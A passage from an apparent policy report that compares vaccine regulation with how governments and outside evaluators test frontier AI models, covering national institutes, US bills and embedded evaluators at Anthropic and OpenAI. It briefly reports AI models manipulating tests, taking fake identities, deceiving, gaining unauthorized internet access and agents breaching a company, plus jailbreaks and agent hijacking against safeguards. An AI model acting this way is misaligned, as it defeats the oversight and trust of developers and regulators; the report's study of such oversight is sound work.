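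Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was harder to identify as a side effect because it has many other causes. In the spring of 2021, Israel reported cases in young men who had received Pfizer's vaccine. In June the CDC estimated 41 reported cases per million second doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines among males aged 12 to 29, and the FDA added a warning. Most patients recovered quickly.

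Limited dose testing may have contributed to myocarditis after vaccination. A company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the smallest effective dose and might be using more vaccine than necessary. Moderna's dose contained more than three times as much active ingredient as Pfizer's, and studies in several countries later found more myocarditis in young men after Moderna's vaccine than after Pfizer's. These findings do not prove that the larger dose caused the difference, or that a smaller one would have protected people equally well.

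### Why the trials missed them

In a trial of 44,000 people, about 22,000 receive the vaccine. If it harms one person in a million, the chance that it harms at least one of them is only 2.2 percent (1 − 0.999999^22,000). Even if one case occurred, investigators could not tell whether the vaccine caused it.

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in a million people, a trial would have to vaccinate about 3 million, or enroll 6 million including the placebo group. The number needed is roughly three divided by the risk. By the same rule, if none of 22,000 vaccinated people suffers a harm, investigators can be 95 percent confident only that its risk is below three in 22,000, or about 1 in 7,300. At a risk just under that, vaccinating 200 million people could injure about 27,000.

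| Harm | Cases per million people vaccinated | Expected cases among 22,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio after Cutter's vaccine, 1955 | 195 | 4.3 | 99% |
| Paralysis after the swine flu vaccine, 1976 | about 10 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Clots after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, 2021 | about 2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| A harm of one in a million | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |

A trial of modern size would probably have caught the Cutter problem if it had used the bad lots. But a trial can only test the lots it uses, so regulators also have to check that a factory makes every later lot the same way. The clots were about a hundred times rarer than the Cutter cases, so only surveillance after release could have found them.

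The third month of follow-up that Toubman suggested would not have helped much in detecting these harms. The clots usually appeared within about two weeks of vaccination and the myocarditis within days. The trials missed them because too few people were enrolled, or too few young men in particular.

### Too slow or too lenient

Critics who thought the FDA's review was too slow pointed out that Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, 2020, nine days before the United States did. Between Pfizer's application and the FDA's decision, COVID-19 killed roughly 1,500 to 2,500 Americans a day. Some economists and activists wanted to deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, which could have shown months earlier whether the vaccines worked.

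The review caused fewer deaths than occurred during those three weeks, because a vaccine takes time to work and companies kept making doses for later use while the FDA read the data. Still, nursing home residents were among the first to be vaccinated and the winter wave was about to peak, so starting nine days earlier would very likely have saved some of them. The FDA had the advantage of analyzing the companies' raw data itself, but nobody has identified a serious problem that it found in those extra days.

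Those who thought the review too lenient had a better argument about what happened after the authorizations. Companies offered the vaccine to people in the placebo groups, which was fair to the volunteers but ended most of the comparison that could have measured long-term effects. GAO's *Federal Efforts Accelerate Vaccine and Therapeutic Development* (2020) also called for more openness about the evidence behind emergency authorizations. Publishing the reviews was a way to provide this without making anyone wait for a vaccine.

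### Existing expertise or new offices

Existing expertise may explain why the FDA could review vaccines quickly in 2020. Operation Warp Speed was new, but its job was to speed up development and production. An FDA centre whose staff had spent years judging trials kept the power to authorize vaccines, and the main system for reporting possible side effects was already 30 years old. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before, but the existing methods for comparing a vaccine with a placebo worked just as well on the new kind.

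The 1955 case complicates this conclusion, because existing expertise helps most when existing methods can measure the new hazard. The Laboratory of Biologics Control belonged to an organization with more than 50 years of experience, but much of that experience was with bacteria and serums. The critical question in 1955 was whether a factory had killed every particle of a virus, and neither the laboratory nor the manufacturers had a reliable way to tell.

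The swine flu campaign of 1976 is another warning. The same regulators, by then at the FDA, had long experience with flu vaccines. The government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came, then stopped because the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one person in 100,000. Even experienced regulators could not have found so small a risk beforehand, because no trial was large enough to detect it.

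New offices also mattered, but over a longer period. The division created in the emergency of 1955 grew into the centre that reviewed the COVID-19 vaccines. So urgency helped build review capacity, but most of the benefit went to later programmes. Money and luck also helped in 2020. The government could afford very large trials of several vaccines at once, and the first two vaccines to finish trials far exceeded the 50 percent efficacy the FDA had asked for. If they had been only slightly effective, the reviewers would have faced a much harder choice under the same pressure.

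### The regulator since 2025

The FDA has since lost some of the experience it relied on in 2020. Peter Marks, who led the biologics centre throughout the pandemic, resigned under pressure in March 2025 and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of spreading misinformation about vaccines. Days later the health department began laying off about 3,500 FDA employees. It said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors, but reviewers depend on the people who arrange meetings, manage records and run laboratories.

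The FDA's new leaders thought their predecessors had been too lenient. In May 2025 they said they would generally want new placebo-controlled trials before approving COVID-19 boosters for healthy people under 65. There is a reasonable case for this, since most people had some immunity by then and the benefit of another dose was less certain. The way they made some decisions is harder to defend. In November the centre's new director, Vinay Prasad, told staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children and that the rules for vaccines would become stricter. He did not publish his evidence. Twelve former FDA commissioners, appointed by presidents of both parties, objected.

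In 2020, companies supported the two-month rule partly because with it they knew in advance what the FDA would accept. In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, objecting to the older vaccine Moderna had used for comparison in its trial. Moderna said the agency had earlier called this design acceptable. About a week later, the FDA agreed to review the vaccine.

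## Government institutes that test AI models

In 2020 the FDA could review COVID-19 vaccines with staff and methods it had built up over decades. The governments that began testing AI models in 2023 had almost nothing comparable. They wanted AI evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. They cared most about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of ability so far, but a handful of private companies owned these models and employed most of the people who understood them.

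### The British institute

In spring 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. When its chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, as it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what AI companies pay senior researchers. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models, some before release.

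Britain therefore built up expert staff within about two years, in the middle of a race, but gave them no authority. No British law requires a company to hand over a model or act on the testers' findings. Leading companies agreed at the summit that governments should test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the institute early access.

In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or free speech. The institute belongs to the government's science and technology department, which also promotes the country's AI industry, so its position is a little like that of the American reactor committee under the Atomic Energy Commission. It has still published awkward findings. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin,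 2026) mentions a report from the institute in which an Anthropic model took on several fake identities.

### The American center

The Biden administration announced a similar institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million the next year. A separate executive order required companies to report very large training runs and the results of certain safety tests to the government. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that companies never had to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the institute with only the access that companies chose to give it.

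In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks and foreign models. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, a Senate committee was looking for a way to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that same week.

The administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. Similar alarm had brought the vaccine regulator money and authority in 1955, but the American center got neither. The government hired a director that same month and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).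 His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the center still had no permanent leader, and its budget was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff have begun to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, under the president's science and cybersecurity advisers.

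Supporters of the move hope it will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the AI industry. The historical cases support the critics more. In the Manhattan Project, Stafford Warren's closeness to General Groves did not lead to a warning for residents near the Trinity test. Critics might worry less if the center still published its results, as the reactor committee does.

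### Legal powers in Europe and China

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the EU's AI Act, which legislators had hurriedly extended to cover models like the one behind ChatGPT. The office had more than 125 staff by 2025, only some of whom work on safety. It has by far the strongest legal powers of the Western bodies, though those powers became enforceable only in August 2026.

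The strictest rules apply to models that may pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The AI Office may demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

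The office does not approve models before release. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code under which they send the office a safety report at about the time of release, so a company has normally decided to release a model before an official reads the evidence. The law applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so the office has little power over a dangerous model that an American company uses only internally.

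China checks AI services before release, but mainly for risks other than dangerous capabilities. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 standard, companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Many of the risks are political, and others concern discrimination or intellectual property. A model could pass these checks and still be very good at planning a cyberattack. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. China's closest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories that represents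 China abroad, and it has no power over companies.

| Body | Resources | What it may demand |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Nothing by law; companies grant access voluntarily |
| US center (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Nothing by law; companies grant access voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Documents, access to models, changes, withdrawal from the market |
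| Cyberspace Administration of China | Part of a national regulator with local offices | A security assessment and registration before public release |

The two bodies that specialize in testing for dangerous abilities have no legal power to stop a model. The Chinese regulator can block a model's public release, but it mostly tests for other things. The EU has come closest to combining testing for dangerous abilities with legal power, although its office still has to hire much of the necessary expertise from outside.

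### A test before release

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It was to share its findings with the companies and work closely with the British institute. The two institutes first tested a model together that autumn, when they examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22. Under the new agreement, the American testers therefore had less than eight weeks to test the model before its release, and probably much less.

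The British and American institutes compared the model with earlier ones on biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of its safeguards. On the British institute's easier hacking tasks, the new model succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the best earlier model. On the American institute's hacking tasks, which came from public competitions, it succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, slightly below the best earlier model's 35 percent. The choice of tasks determined whether the new model looked more dangerous than the earlier one, so a single score is limited evidence of how dangerous a model is.

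The clearest result was that jailbreaks anyone could find online defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

They published their report on November 19, four weeks after the release, and recorded no change that Anthropic had made because of the tests. Anthropic had decided that the model needed no stronger protection than its predecessor. That decision may well have been right, since the tests found no large increase in dangerous abilities. This first joint test is therefore evidence that the institutes could get access to a model and measure its abilities, but not that they influenced what Anthropic did.

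### Changes that followed government findings

Better evidence of influence comes from 2025. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. The American center then found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

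The British institute had begun testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI gave its testers unreleased versions of the system, some with protections removed, and let them see the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company made engineering fixes and retrained its filters in response. Anthropic gave similar access to both governments' testers. After the testers found a jailbreak that disguised harmful requests to get past its filters, Anthropic redesigned the filter system instead of blocking only that attack.

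These accounts come from the companies, which like to be seen cooperating. Still, the accounts describe specific flaws that the companies would probably not have fixed so soon without the institutes' testing, so the institutes were effective in these cases. Deep access seems to have mattered more than legal power. The companies also had good reason to make the fixes, because a security flaw in a product is bad for business and a filter is fairly cheap to change. Neither company reported delaying a launch because of these findings. The same testers might have much less influence if they concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

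By late 2026 the American government was apparently making that kind of decision without a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal to require approval before each release as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The administration's public policy is looser, and it has not explained how it will check that companies keep to the voluntary White House accord of September. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A president can get a company to delay a release without a law, but the company cannot know the standard in advance, and the next president can drop the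 practice immediately.

### Size compared with older regulators

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine systems of inspection and audit, including those for nuclear power and medicines. They recommended that governments run the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave the more routine audits to private firms under public supervision. They estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for this work.

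The American center is far below that level. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had almost 2,900 staff in 2024 and a budget of more than $900 million, around 90 times the center's. Even before adjusting for inflation, NASA paid Boeing seven times the center's annual budget for one year of checks on Apollo.

Judging the institutes by total size is harsh, though, because they have few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. The British institute has about 20 technical staff for each laboratory, and the American center has $2 million a year for each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 30 people for each of the country's 94 power reactors, although many of its staff oversee other things, such as medical uses of radioactive material. By this measure, Britain's institute is a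 respectable size. In total staff, it is also not much smaller than the group of about 150 people who oversaw American vaccines a year after the Cutter disaster.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were drafting the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. It would also have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock considered it the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the provision on state laws. Later that month a House committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to make CAISI permanent and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

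Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23 with four other members from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, this version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version.

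By early December, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Safety standards |
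|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | It could block dangerous models | No binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval | Developers must qualify for a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halt | Set by the government |

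Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which would close the gap in the European law. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or require a certain amount of human oversight, which would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. In Gan's model of a technology race, a safety rule worked far better when combined with a rule on speed, and only the SAFE AI Act has anything like a rule on speed.

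The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but until the other measures began, the Secretary would have few people to advise on when to use that power. The Laboratory of Biologics Control was in a similar position before the Cutter outbreak.

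The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would depend on private verifiers, so they could not work fully until there were enough qualified ones. A few nonprofits such as METR already test frontier models, but in a comment on an earlier plan, the Institute for Security and Technology observed that the rest of the market would have to be built from scratch. Because there were only about five companies to examine, the Institute thought government testing might be faster as well as more independent.

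### Delay, capture and competence

The most common objection to all of these bodies is that they would slow down domestic companies while foreign ones carried on. Some critics worry mainly about overlapping rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) calls for a single federal law that overrides state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That complaint is reasonable, and the December bills would not resolve it, but it is about how many regulators there should be. A company that must satisfy several states might even save time if they all accepted one good federal test.

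Testing need not take long if it starts early, as the FDA's vaccine review did in 2020. The American and British testers examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet while Anthropic was still preparing its release. But a regulator that found a serious danger would delay the release, and a less careful foreign rival close behind could then win the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A country can reduce this problem by applying its rules to every company that sells there, as the EU does, but it cannot bind a rival government's secret project.

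Another objection is that companies would capture the regulator, so that it came to serve their interests. There is some reason for concern. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports on a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The American center also relies on industry for some of its tools. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which builds its own advanced models, owns nearly half of Scale. This doesn't show that the test is bad, but NASA had the same difficulty when Boeing was checking a rocket it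 had partly built.

Companies sometimes favor a stronger regulator. OpenAI, for example, urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The usual remedy for capture is to keep companies from writing the standards or choosing the tests. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer competing private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that verifiers should answer for real-world results. Private verification could work if the government chose the verifier or punished poor work. If each developer picked its own verifier and poor work went unpunished, verifiers would have a reason to be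 lenient.

The objection about staff is the most serious in the American case. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for approval before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new frontier model. The federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, a fraction of what a leading researcher can earn at an AI company. Britain also pays much less than the companies, yet it hired more than 100 technical people. It offered them interesting work, unusual access to models and a government that wanted the institute to succeed. The United States has far more AI researchers to recruit from, so its difficulties probably come more from $10 million budgets and directors who leave within months than from a general inability of governments to hire experts.

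### Safety inside a state-run project

All of these proposals assume that private companies will keep building the models, but some writers have considered what would happen if the government took over. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a project in which the government would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety. The companies could do low-risk work freely, would have to accept audits of medium-risk work, and could train the riskiest models only in secure government data centers cut off from the internet. The project would build models more powerful than any company could yet afford, so that researchers could find the dangers years before such models made commercial sense. The essay argued that ordinary regulation would be too slow and that established industries would co-opt it.

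This plan would end the race among American companies and give reviewers full access to the models, but it would also lead to the most dangerous models being developed sooner. If the secure data centers failed to contain one, the project would have caused the accident it was meant to prevent. Foreign governments would probably speed up their own AI development if they saw the project as a bid for dominance.

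Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but argues that anyone who starts one should build safety functions into it from the beginning. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or forbid the training of a new model. Before each stage, the developers would have to present a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to proceed). A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

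Under the plan, technical staff would also report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute measures the training effort behind a model, counting better algorithms as well as more computing power. In 2025 OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time it doubled, while Anthropic's called for them after a fourfold increase and Google's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would have tested six times, Anthropic three times and Google twice. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to act. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from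 nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

The Manhattan Project had none of these arrangements, and Groves would have found a board that answered to Congress much harder to ignore than his own doctors. But a state-run project makes the government both developer and reviewer, as it was at Mayak and in the Atomic Energy Commission. Secrecy would also keep outsiders from noticing if the board gave in. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a careless central project could do more damage than leaving development to companies. The project's leaders would therefore need to be willing to abandon the goal if the evidence turned against it. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not abandon theirs even when Germany surrendered.

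## Outside evaluators and internal review at AI companies

Government institutes have mostly tested AI models shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using them internally for some time. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to embed outside evaluators in the companies, with some of the access that staff have. Both companies also delayed some of their own work for safety reasons. They took these steps voluntarily, so they decided what the evaluators could see and what to do about the findings.

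### Why testing moved inside

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models. In 2025 it had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3 model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough alone to manage the risk.

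Outside testers could not publish freely either. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms at the time. Testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI had to review and approve what they published, including any alarming findings. It did approve several reports. OpenAI offered to pay testers regardless of their findings, though some declined payment.

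In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. A model can do serious damage while the company uses it internally, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In Apollo's main example, OpenAI's agents recently breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final version of the model existed, so testing that version could not have caught it.

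METR tried deeper access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), all four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12.

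### The terms at the two companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had begun working inside the company. Six people received laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

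OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four assessors, each working on a different topic. METR was to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests had missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, was to judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar problems. Apollo was to examine four claims:

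- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. That seems right, although the work may still make the models safer.

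| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records for each assessment |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | One agreed topic for each assessor |
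| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential or non-public information |
| Delay | First reports came out a week after the fieldwork ended | OpenAI can request delays |
| Publication | No veto | Independent, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | None for METR's first assessment, apart from free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI pays for its computing |

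OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This access was too narrow for Apollo to tell whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, which is one of its four claims.

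Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in interviews unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule is defensible because an employee can be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish warnings that people mention only in conversation.

The assessors kept the right to describe these limits. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible groups in, and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

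### METR's first reports from Anthropic

METR published its first results from this closer relationship with Anthropic on November 5. The fieldwork ran from August 12, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, to October 29. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data.

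METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, and this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

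Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Readers could see even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers, which is plausible because the evidence concerned how to build AI faster, but the redactions prevent other researchers from repeating the analysis. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

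METR's access was more clearly useful when it compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

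METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company in this position can easily dismiss the crossing because the danger still seems small. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that companies should honor thresholds even then, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons to make an exception.

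An earlier review had a more direct result. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. So METR has influenced how Anthropic describes its risks, but there is no public evidence yet that METR has changed which models Anthropic trains or releases.

### How independent the evaluators are

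Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He also thinks that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

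The complaint about social ties is fair, but a strict rule against them would be hard to apply now, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them and many of those people know one another. The evaluators could reduce the problem by keeping people off assessments where they have a close personal connection. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies, which helps, although OpenAI still has to approve each member of Transluce's team.

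A bigger weakness is that the companies can end the access. If Anthropic shut METR out after a critical report, people would notice, which gives METR some protection. That protection is much weaker against small, gradual restrictions like those Apollo describes at OpenAI. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

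Closer access also makes evaluators more attractive targets for attack. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at its expense. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data but failed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds a company's secrets needs security nearly as strong as the company's own, which is expensive for a small nonprofit.

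### Pauses and a shelved model

The companies' own safety staff have affected development more visibly than outsiders have. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. On September 20 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that second pause lasted until October 1, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

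During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, also reported that the model was more deceptive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

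In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended).

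| Decision | What outsiders could see | What depends on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, September 20 to October 1 | An announcement while the pause was under way | That training stopped, and why |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No release in October, and a successor in November | The test results behind the decision |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A public commitment | That training would otherwise have started earlier |

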